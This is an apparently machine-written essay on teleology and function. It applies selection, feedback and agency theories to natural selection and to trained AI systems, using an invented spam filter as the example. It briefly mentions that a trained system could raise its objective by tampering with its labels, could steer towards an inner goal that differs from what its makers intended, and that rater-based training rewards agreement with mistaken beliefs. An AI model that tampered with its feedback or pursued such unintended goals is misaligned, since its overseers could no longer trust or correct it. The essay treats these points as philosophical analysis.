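# The purpose of complex optimised systems, and whether artificial ones evolve in a direction

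## What is being asked about purpose and direction

Teleology means explaining a thing by what it is for, or by the end it tends towards. In 1628 William Harvey wrote that the heart's chief function was to pump blood to the extremities of the body, and biologists still write this way about sickle-cell genes and dinosaur feathers. Few biologists expect to do without such language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), though philosophers disagree about what makes it true. People also talk this way about markets, and about computer programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line.

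Hearts and trained programs, unlike rocks, are *optimised systems*, meaning that their make-up results from repeatedly keeping the variants that score better on some criterion. People choose some of these criteria, such as the share of emails sorted correctly, but not others, such as the number of surviving young. Markets fit the definition more loosely. The firms in them are better examples, because firms that lose money close and others copy the survivors' methods.

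### Three questions under one word

Someone who asks about the "purpose" of an optimised system may want to know what it is for, what it now aims at, or where it is heading. The answers can differ even in ordinary cases.

The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure and only an activity or process can have a goal. A system is *goal-directed* when it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. The regulation of water in human blood is a standard example, because the level returns to about 90 per cent whether it has risen or fallen.

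Some behaviour has both a goal and a function, and the two can differ. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright wrote that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can confirm with a lamp, but that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but he accepts the distinction. The animals steer by light, and the habit evolved because of a benefit that usually goes along with light.

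A system can have a direction without having an aim. Here, a system has a *direction* if some quantity reliably rises or falls as the system changes, so that an observer can partly predict its later state. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) imagined two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster. The faster strain's share will rise, and anyone who knows the two division times can work out by how much, yet nothing in the flask is trying to bring that about. TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* contrasts a stockbroker, who seeks a profit, with a stock market, which seeks nothing and only has outcomes. Most biologists think evolution is like the market in that it has no goals, although the organisms it produces do.

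### How natural selection keeps some variants

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in fitness).
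3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. *Fitness* here measures only how much a variant contributes to later generations or versions, not its strength or merit.

The conditions don't require genes, scarcity or organisms. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture, and the bacteria can evolve even with unlimited broth. Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences may evolve, including any *replicator*, a thing whose copies also carry its variations. However, Lewontin complained that there was far more theory than evidence for selection on anything other than individuals.

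One of his exceptions was a set of test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. They mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA and an RNA molecule to serve as a template. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original under particular conditions. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mixture that starts half and half will hold about 1,450 mutants for every original after 41 minutes. The mutant's advantage depended on the environment. Without the chemical, both types doubled every 1.0 minute, so selection favoured neither, and any change in their proportions would have been *drift*, change that no criterion favours or opposes.

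### How training keeps some variants

The usual way to train a program is *gradient descent*. Suppose a company sells an email filter that gives every word a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a total z, then converts z into the probability p that the message is spam, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights are the filter's *parameters*, the numbers that training changes. A filter this simple might have thousands of parameters, while large neural networks have billions.

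The company also needs an *objective*, a written formula that training raises or lowers. Here it is a loss, a number that measures error. For a message that a user marked as spam the loss is −ln p, and for any other message it is −ln(1 − p), so confident mistakes cost the most. One step of training then runs as follows:

1. The filter scores a batch of messages that already carry users' labels.
2. Calculus gives a slope for each weight: how fast the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
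3. Every weight moves a short way downhill.

In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size.

Suppose the filter gives a newsletter a 0.20 probability of being spam, and the user has marked it as spam. The loss is 1.61. The word "unsubscribe" occurs once in the message, so the slope for its weight is p − 1, or −0.8. With a step size of 0.5, that weight goes up by 0.4. If nothing else changes, the filter now gives the newsletter a probability of 0.27, and the loss falls to 1.30. Training repeats steps like this many times. The "variants" are neighbouring settings of the weights. Gradient descent uses the slopes to find neighbours that should score better, without trying them one by one, and replaces the old setting with one of them.

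*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but a person or a program can score an attempt. The system chooses an action partly at random and receives a numerical reward. In the simplest version, training then makes the action more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. The rule is θ becomes θ + η(R − b)∇ln π(a), where R is the reward, b the average reward and π(a) the probability that the system gave to the action it took. For example, a later filter might deliver, hold or block a message, and receive 1 if the user doesn't complain and 0 if the user does. If it receives 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four similar messages, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two choices that received 1 more likely and the others less likely. The system can't be rewarded for an action it never tries, so random choice plays a role rather like that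 of mutation.

Neither gradient descent nor reinforcement learning is natural selection on a strict reading of Lewontin's conditions. Gradient descent works on a single set of parameters, with no population and no offspring. Reinforcement learning comes somewhat closer, because the attempts vary and the successful ones become more common. The conditions fit best when a company builds several versions of a program, drops some and makes the next generation from the rest.

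### What the makers want and what the process keeps

A system's *design intention* is what its makers want it to do. The makers of the invented filter want it to block fraud, but they have no formula for fraud, so they settle for an objective they can compute, which is agreement with users' labels. Users label dull newsletters as spam as well as fraudulent emails, so a filter that agrees with them will block both.

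The company then releases several versions and keeps whichever loses the fewest customers. Customer loss is then the *selection criterion*, meaning whatever actually determines which variants survive, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If customers leave more readily over a missing invoice than over a scam that got through, the company will end up with a lenient filter without anyone deciding that fraud matters less. The weights within each version are fitted to users' labels, but the company chooses between versions by customer losses, so the two levels can conflict. Biology has similar conflicts. Lewontin reports that in the mould *Aspergillus*, one mutant particle crowds out the normal particles inside a cell, but a mould that has only mutant particles dies.

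It is harder to say whether the filter has an *inner goal*, an outcome that a trained system itself steers towards and that may differ from its objective. Quite possibly it has none, and blocking newsletters doesn't show that it has one, since a fixed list of weighted words would do the same. A better test would resemble the experiment with the plankton and the lamp. Somebody would disguise the newsletters, or send them by another route, and see whether the filter found a new way to block them without more training. If a more capable filter did so, its inner goal might be an inbox free of tedious mail. That would differ from what its makers asked for and also from its objective, agreement with the labels, which a system could also increase by tampering with the labels.

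The question "What is the filter for?" has at least three possible answers: stopping fraud, matching labels and keeping customers. What the filter itself aims at is a separate question. The direction in which it changes from one version to the next depends on what annoys customers, which may shift from year to year.

### From final causes to "teleonomy"

Philosophers argued about such cases long before anyone knew of selection. In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause. The last, later called the final cause, is the end for which something happens, as when a man walks for the sake of his health. Plato had attributed nature's purposes to a divine craftsman, but Aristotle placed them inside living things. He also denied that purpose needs deliberation, since spiders make webs without planning them.

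Aristotle also considered a rival explanation that now looks modern. Front teeth might come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity alone, and creatures whose parts happened to fit together might have survived while the rest perished, as Empedocles supposed. Aristotle rejected this because teeth come up the same way always or nearly always, and the results of chance do not. He argued that everything is either coincidence or for an end, so teeth must be for an end. The rival account, at least as he reports it, lacked Lewontin's third condition, heredity, which explains why a lucky arrangement keeps coming back once it has survived.

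Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), called organised beings "natural purposes". Auguste Nahas explains in *Organisms as Agents* (2025) that this phrase rests on a comparison with machines. A watch and an animal both have an order that matter would be very unlikely to produce on its own. But a watch gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an animal grows, repairs itself and reproduces, and each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others. Kant thought human beings cannot help seeing organisms as purposes because of the limits of their own understanding, and he did not conclude that nature really has purposes.

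Darwin's theory of 1859 explained how living things came to look designed without a designer, but readers have never agreed on how it affected teleology. The biologist Michael Ghiselin credited Darwin with getting rid of it. The botanist Asa Gray thought Darwin had brought it back into natural science. In a letter *To Asa Gray* of June 1874, Darwin replied that the remark on teleology "pleases me especially".

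By the middle of the twentieth century, the word "teleology" had a bad reputation. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist of the period, listed the usual objections: teleology invokes a mysterious life-force, makes the future cause the present, leaves no room for mechanism and attributes minds to things that have none. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed a replacement, "teleonomic". (The psychologist Floyd Allport had used the same word in 1937, but Pittendrigh apparently didn't know this.) In *Teleonomy*, Boris Hennig (2011) takes Pittendrigh's main idea to be that biologists can describe a thing as directed at an end without using that end to explain it. Hennig finds this distinction useful. He also finds no support in Aristotle for the doctrine Pittendrigh wanted to escape, that ends bring about their own causes.

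Mayr redefined the word, calling a process teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, above all a genetic one. Because the program exists before the process starts, no future event has to cause the process. Nahas shows that the two concepts are quite different. Pittendrigh's covers everything adapted about an organism, including antlers, and so bears on what things are for, whereas Mayr's covers only activities under way, which is closer to what they aim at. A torpedo in storage is therefore not teleonomic in Mayr's sense. His definition does include the knee reflex, which is as much the product of a program as any migration, but Ernest Nagel objected that nobody would call the reflex goal-directed. Mayr firmly denied that evolution itself is directed at goals, writing that natural selection "rewards current success but never sets up future goals".

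These arguments have produced four views of purpose. In the selection view, a thing's purpose is the effect that led past selection, or a designer, to keep it. In the self-maintenance view, purpose lies in how a system regulates and sustains itself now, as a heart does when it pumps the blood that feeds its own muscle. In the observer view, a purpose is part of the most useful description of a system, so the same system may have one purpose, several or none, depending on who is describing it and why. In the survival view, any lasting system has only one real purpose, to persist and leave copies of itself, whatever its makers intended.

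## Purpose as what a system was selected or designed to do

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but we don't think hearts are for making it. On the selection view, this is because pumping kept our ancestors alive long enough to breed, while the noise was a by-product. The *selected function* of a part or trait is the effect that led selection to keep it in the past.

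According to *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020), the French philosopher had worked out most of this theory by 1900. Goblot noticed that blood cells can take up carbon monoxide as well as oxygen, yet physiologists call only the uptake of oxygen a function. He thought this was because only the uptake of oxygen helps explain why the cells are there. He argued that natural selection shows how, without a divine plan or a vital force, a thing's effects could explain why it exists.

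### Wright, Millikan and Neander

Larry Wright, who also discussed the plankton that steer by light, gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1973. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright wanted a formula that would fit both corkscrews and hearts, and that creationists and Darwinians could both use. The word "because" therefore covers both a designer's foresight and a history of selection, but it is so broad that the formula also counts effects that aren't functions. In Boorse's 1976 counterexample, which *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) repeats, a leak in a gas hose poisons anyone who tries to mend it. The leak is still there because it poisons people, but poisoning people is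 hardly its function. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man can't let go of a pole because of the electric current running through him, and added the requirement that the effect be some sort of benefit. Condition 1 causes a separate problem, because a heart that has stopped doesn't pump. Under the formula it therefore seems to have no function, though a doctor would want to say that it is failing to perform one.

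Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, working independently in the early 1980s, dropped condition 1 and named selection as the process behind condition 2. Under Neander's 1991 definition, which covers physiology, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the organ. A leak in a hose has no such ancestry, so it has no function. A stopped heart still has its function, because the definition refers to what earlier hearts did. Millikan's broader version covers anything copied because of its effects, including ideas that people pass on to one another.

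The view's main advantage over its best-known rival, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, is that it can describe malfunction. Cummins defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to an activity of the larger system that somebody wants to explain. On this account, a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin seems not to have the function of secreting it, whereas a doctor would want to say that it has this function but isn't performing it. Some of Cummins's supporters reply that biology can do without the concept of malfunction. Others define malfunction as statistically unusual performance, but then a defect would no longer count as a malfunction once most of the population had it.

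The selection view also removes the old worry that explaining something by its purpose means the future causes the present. Today's hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so the causes come before their effects. Even García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), who reject the selection view, accept this point in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*.

Defenders of this view must decide how far back in a trait's history to look. The ancestors of penguins flew, but nobody would say that a flipper is for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in the early 1990s that only recent selection should count. Recent selection can maintain a trait without visibly changing it. For example, it favours pumping when it removes new mutations that weaken the heart.

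### Selection without offspring

A young brain grows many more connections between neurons than it will keep. Connections whose signals tend to fire together survive, and most of the others disappear. Connections don't reproduce, so on Neander's definition this process gives the survivors no function. In 2011 Justin Garson proposed widening the theory so that *differential retention*, in which some things are kept and others lost, could count as selection even if nothing reproduces. A surviving connection's function would then be to do whatever caused it to outlast its competitors. García-Valdecasas and Deacon recount that Garson has since applied the same reasoning to learning and antibody production.

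Without the requirement of reproduction, the theory again risks counting too many things as having a purpose. Granite pebbles outlast chalk ones on a beach because they are harder, but it would be odd to say that their hardness is for lasting. A defender can answer that connections in the brain compete, so one survives partly by displacing another, whereas granite pebbles don't displace chalk ones. Requiring competition seems reasonable, but it makes trained programs a difficult case, because gradient descent adjusts a single set of parameters with no competitors.

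Butlin thinks the analogy between training and selection is imperfect but good enough to support functions. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that natural selection and learning from feedback have something important in common: both cause a feature to persist because of its effects, and both build systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. Applied to the invented spam filter, Butlin's comparison comes out like this:

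| | Natural selection | Training the filter |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | One set of weights |
| Features kept or altered | Inherited traits | The value of each weight |
| Input | Conditions facing a generation | A batch of messages |
| Output | Effects of the traits | A probability for each message |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | Error against users' labels |

The filter is simple enough that we can check whether a weight persists because of its effects. If a word never occurs more than once in a message, the slope for its weight is proportional to the average of p − y over the messages that contain it, where p is the filter's probability of spam and y is 1 if the user marked the message as spam and 0 if not. The weight can stop moving only when that average is zero. If users marked 600 of the 1,000 training messages containing "unsubscribe" as spam, the weight settles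 when the filter's probabilities for those messages average 0.60. If somebody lowers the weight until the average is 0.50, the slope turns negative and further training pushes the weight back up.

So the weight has its value because, at that value, the filter agrees with users overall about messages containing "unsubscribe". In this respect, the weight is much more like a heart than a pebble. Training also corrects the weight whenever something disturbs it, similar to how selection keeps hearts pumping by removing harmful mutations.

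Other features of the filter fail the same test. If a word never appears in the training messages, its slope is always zero, and its weight keeps its starting value. If two words always appear together, their weights get identical slopes at every step, so training fits the sum of the two weights but doesn't change the difference between them. That difference is an accident, like the redness of heart muscle. Training leaves many features of large networks undetermined in this way, which is a reason to look for functions in circuits or combinations of weights before looking in single weights.

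In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply the same view to language models. They hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its part in reducing the loss during training.

A strict reader may still object that the weight never beat a rival, because the neighbouring values existed only as a calculation. Garson makes a related criticism of Goblot, who treated natural selection and intelligent design as two forms of one process, a choice among possibilities. Garson replies that there is no such single process, and that "selection for an advantage" means one thing when a person chooses and another when organisms compete. Gradient descent doesn't fit either meaning neatly. It favours some settings over others without trying them all, as a designer might, but nobody has to think of the settings. The case for giving the weight a function therefore depends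 on Shea's point about persistence, and someone who insists on real competitors will not accept it.

### Which kinds of training give a system goals

Something can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does. Butlin asks what else a trained system needs to have goals of its own, starting from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Some state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, that makes the pecking an action.

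Butlin objects that AlexNet would pass this test, even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its makers trained it by *supervised learning*, in which each training example comes with the right answer. Patterns of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to trigger the label "panda", and training preserved the weights responsible because of that correlation.

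In Butlin's view, what AlexNet lacks is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. It receives the right answer for each picture, and its answer has no influence on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward instead of the right answer, and its action helps to determine the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves that estimate towards

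R + γQ(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

A spam filter, for example, might either ask the user whether a sender is genuine or deliver the message without asking. Asking annoys the user and earns a reward of −0.2, but it leads to a situation worth 5 because the filter then has more information. Delivering the message without asking earns 1 and leads to a situation worth 3. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimate for asking moves towards −0.2 + 4.5 = 4.3 and the estimate for delivering moves towards 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. The filter learns to ask despite the immediate penalty, because the update credits asking with the later reward it makes possible.

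Butlin defines an agent as a system that has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs. The learning process must use information about how outputs alter later inputs, and must work to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. Only such systems have goals in his sense, so he counts reinforcement learners as agents but not image classifiers, translation tools or ordinary spam filters.

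On Butlin's account, though, not every system that learns by reinforcement has a goal. He excludes systems that only learn which of several actions brings the most reward while everything else stays the same. The filter that delivers, holds or blocks messages is one of these if what it does with one message has no effect on the next, so it would have functions but no goal. The filter that asks questions would count as having a goal.

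Butlin's account also treats a system's history as more important than its behaviour. A system keeps its goals after engineers freeze its weights, because its past learning still explains what it does. But if engineers record everything a reinforcement learner does and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it, Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even if it does exactly what the original would do in every situation. Many engineers will find this hard to accept, because the copy is exactly as goal-directed as the original.

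Butlin explicitly uses "goal" to mean a standard for judging a system's actions, and doesn't claim that the system has an aim in mind. His argument therefore doesn't show that a reinforcement learner has reward as its inner goal, since training could produce a system that steers towards something else.

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. He added that, to be an agent, a language system would need training in which its outputs did affect its later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on complete answers appears to meet both requirements, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer. This is even clearer when the training tasks have many steps and the model's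 commands change what it reads next.

### Objections to relying on history

William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published. García-Valdecasas and Deacon list this among the standard objections to defining function by selection. If function depends on selection, the objection goes, Harvey knew nothing of what made his claim true and was just lucky. But Harvey could have recognised the heart's function without knowing about selection, just as people recognised water long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Neander and Millikan both say they are not analysing what speakers ordinarily mean by "function", so Harvey's ignorance of selection does little to undermine their accounts.

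The first useful mutation is a harder case. When the first butterfly with eyespots that draw a bird's attack away from its body appears, the spots save its life, but they have no history of selection and so, on this view, no function. Garson accepts this, and holds that nothing in biology has a function until it has been through a few rounds of selection. Goblot had already given what is probably the best defence, which is that the new trait is useful but only its descendants will exist because it was useful. The drawback is that a biologist studying that butterfly would have to call the spots useful and avoid the word "function". The delay hardly matters in machine learning, because a circuit that happens to help at the random starting point can acquire a function within a few steps of training.

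Philosophers have also imagined a "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. It has no ancestors, so its heart pumps but has no selected function. Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion that the replica would not immediately be an agent. One could say instead that it is useful to describe the replica as if it had the usual history. A participant in the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that this gives up the theory, since function would no longer depend on actual history.

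The swampman example is a limited objection to applying the theory to trained systems. A copied file of weights gets its numbers from the original's training, so it is not a swampman. A true swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network. With billions of parameters this will never happen in practice, but the theory still has the awkward implication that two identical files could differ in what their parts are for.

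García-Valdecasas and Deacon add four criticisms. Two concern a "bare" version of the theory, on which any trait that parents pass on has a function. That would give functions to the redness of heart muscle and to the impacted wisdom teeth that trouble about a quarter of people. Both criticisms of this version are fair, but they do not apply to Neander's definition, which requires the effect to have *caused* the selection, because hearts were never selected for being red. García-Valdecasas and Deacon acknowledge that some versions of the theory include this requirement, and they treat those versions separately.

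García-Valdecasas and Deacon's other two criticisms apply to every version of the selection view. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work, and that a trait must already benefit an organism before selection can preserve it, so tracing its function back through earlier selection leads to a regress. A defender can agree that the benefit comes first. The first heart that pumped had a useful effect but no function, and the regress stops there. The selection view is meant to explain why animals have hearts, and it leaves the question of how hearts pump to physiology. García-Valdecasas and Deacon prefer to define function by the work an organism does now to keep itself from running down, which is a form of the self-maintenance view. "Passive filter" is also a poor description of gradient descent, which computes the direction in which to move each weight and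 then moves it.

### Flies, dark specks and facts

A frog will shoot out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Some state in its brain triggers the tongue. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, what that state represents depends on its function, or on the function of whatever produces or uses it. The main attraction of these theories is that they allow for mistakes. If a state represented whatever caused it, a frog that snapped at a pellet would have correctly detected a pellet.

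A system's history seems to support several answers about what it was selected to do, which is known as the *indeterminacy problem*. Ancestral frogs did equally well by snapping at flies, at food or at small dark moving things, because these were mostly the same objects where the frogs lived. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* divides the problem in two, using dragonflies as the example. Dragonflies have neurons that respond to small moving targets, and they catch their prey up to 95 per cent of the time. The first part of the problem is where to stop along the chain of causes, which runs from the mosquito through the light it reflects to the pattern on the dragonfly's retina. The second is how to describe the mosquito, since it is at once an insect, a small thing and something nutritious.

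Millikan's solution is to look at the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system succeeded in the past only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means "frog food". Artiga thinks this rules out other links in the chain of causes, such as patterns of light, because they didn't feed the frog. The solution doesn't determine whether the signal means "insect", "small" or "nutritious", because all three help to explain why the catch benefited the frog.

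Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show that Millikan's answer can also look wrong. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation made some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to look at red things, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favoured the mutation only because it kept them away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the brain state that red produces in them means "no snorf here". Yet they would walk straight up to a red flag planted among the snorf. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the brain state's meaning. Still, Pietroski's thought experiment suggests that predicting what a kimu will do next requires knowing what it responds to rather than how the response benefited its ancestors.

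Recent work on language models raises a version of this problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; journal version February 2026), argues that a model trained on text can represent things other than text if two conditions hold. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, however indirectly, and training must have kept the state because it carries that information. The 2023 version calls next-word prediction the model's "proximate" function. An "ultimate" function can come from fine-tuning, in which people rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and reinforcement learning then favours the kind of answer they rank highly. A model fine-tuned this way has the function of producing true statements, so a false one is a genuine error.

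They are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. Their best example is a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game, which may learn to track the board position because this improves its predictions.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws a different conclusion from the same history. It argues that a model's internal features at first represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then makes them represent what people believe rather than the world. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2026) takes a compatible view of a simpler technology. He argues that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in many language programs, describe the contexts in which words appear.

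Cases where the facts differ from raters' beliefs can show which of the two training selects for. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will rank an answer that repeats the mistake above one that corrects it, and training will strengthen whatever produced the mistake. So when people supply the scores, training selects for agreement with what raters believe, and it selects for truth only as far as the raters know it. If a program checks the answers instead, as it can for arithmetic, the reward depends on the facts. A single model may well contain some features selected for matching beliefs and others selected for matching facts.

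Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, rejects the whole teleosemantic approach. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its force when the criterion is whether language sounds right. The objection is strongest for models that only predict text. It is weaker for the robot-control models that Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, because their training keeps some internal states that help the machine act successfully.

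### What the spam filter is for

On the selection view, the purpose of the spam filter's weights is to match users' labels, and the purpose of the surviving version's leniency is to keep customers, although nobody planned it. The makers wanted to stop fraud, but that is a selected function of either only to the extent that users label fraud correctly and leave when they encounter it.

Suppose a fake charity sends a touching appeal that users like and never mark as spam. If the spam filter delivers it, the filter's weights are doing what training selected them to do, but the filter has failed by its makers' standard. The same is true if it blocks a dull but honest newsletter.

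*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues for the makers' standard, counting as makers anyone who designs, deploys or uses a system. It calls a function set by this standard a "deployment function". However, engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that such parts therefore can't get functions from anyone's intentions. The abstract responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, and the minerals contribute to that. In the same way, a circuit in the filter could have the function of detecting forged addresses if that helps to stop fraud, even if no engineer has noticed it.

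The abstract also argues that researchers who study the insides of networks care about present uses and not about training history. Present uses do determine which behaviour counts as a fault. Delivering the fake appeal is a fault because people rely on the filter to stop fraud, however it was trained. But those researchers also want to predict faults, and they need the training history to do so. Anyone who knows that users' labels shaped the weights can predict that a scam people enjoy reading will probably get through.

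## Purpose as feedback and self-maintenance

On the selection view, purpose depends on the past, so a swampman's heart has no function, and neither do the eyespots of the first butterfly to have them. On another approach, purpose depends only on what a system does now. A torpedo that homes in on a ship's noise corrects its course whoever built it, and someone who watched it for a few minutes could work out where it was heading without knowing its history.

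### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of *negative feedback*, in which a system responds to the gap between its present state and its goal in a way that tends to close the gap.

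The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth joined them in writing up the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They argue that not all machines are purposeful. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final state. A gun may be used for a purpose, but it can be fired just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

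A simplified torpedo might steer like this:

1. Sensors measure the error e, which is the angle between the torpedo's course and the direction of the noise.
2. The rudder turns the torpedo towards the noise through an angle of k × e, where k is a number that the designers chose.
3. The sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats.

If the ship hardly moves, each cycle leaves an error of (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If a current knocks the torpedo off course, the error grows and the next few turns remove it. But with k = 2.5, the torpedo overshoots. An error of 20 degrees on one side becomes 30 on the other, then 45 back on the first, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw a striking likeness between these swings and the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such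 a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

Gradient descent follows the same arithmetic in simple cases. Suppose the loss for a single weight θ is ½(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value. The slope is then θ − θ*, so each step multiplies this difference by 1 − η, where η is the step size. A step size of 0.5 halves the weight's distance from θ* at each step, and one of 2.5 increases it by half. By the 1943 standard, then, training is itself a purposeful process, whether or not the program it produces is purposeful.

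Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" to mean "controlled by negative feedback". Like the selection view, this avoids making the future cause the present, because the torpedo responds to an error that exists now. They class a snake's strike as purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for new information to alter it. They also distinguish teleological systems that only follow a target, as an amoeba does, from those that predict, as a cat does when it runs to where the mouse is about to be.

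### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, like Gerd Sommerhoff before him, defined goal-directedness by two tests that both animals and machines could pass. Behaviour is *plastic* if it reaches the same end from different starting points, and *persistent* if it still does so after disturbances. The regulation of water in the blood passes both tests, because the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

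Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl passes too. It ends up at the bottom wherever someone lets it go, and it returns there after a push, but nobody thinks that it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and goes through the extra requirements with which Nagel, or someone defending him, might exclude the marble. None of them works:

| Extra requirement | Why it fails |
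|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
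| Restoring forces are independent of disturbing forces | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, which match one to the other |
| The balance comes from how the system is built, not just from laws of nature | It admits the marble, which no longer returns if someone smashes the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | It admits a pendulum with enough gadgets attached |

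For the last of these, Bedau imagines a pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The system is very complicated and indirect, but it is still only a pendulum.

Bedau concludes that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it benefits nothing, not because the marble is too simple. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside its head and used them to keep its balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but the animal would benefit. We would then naturally say that the organ had a function and served a goal. On this view, behaviour is goal-directed only if it is good for something that can be better or worse off, such as a person, an animal or a plant.

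This works well for the marble but less well for machines that malfunction. If, after a war had ended, a torpedo turned round and homed in on the submarine that fired it, it would benefit nobody. It would still correct its course as persistently as before, and the crew would be right to predict that dodging wouldn't help. Bedau could say that the torpedo belongs to a type that normally benefits its users, but its goal would then depend partly on things other than what it is doing now.

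Another response is that a system counts as goal-directed only when people take an interest in its end state. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals even though nobody is interested in them, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. But in a passage that appears in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

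### Guidance from outside

In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), the biologist Daniel McShea accepts that the marble is goal-directed. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with the marble near the bottom of the scale and animals far above it. Nagel feared that a concept that applied to nearly everything would be useless. McShea answers that we can still measure how reliably a thing recovers from disturbances, how wide a range of starting points it can succeed from, and how complex its guidance is.

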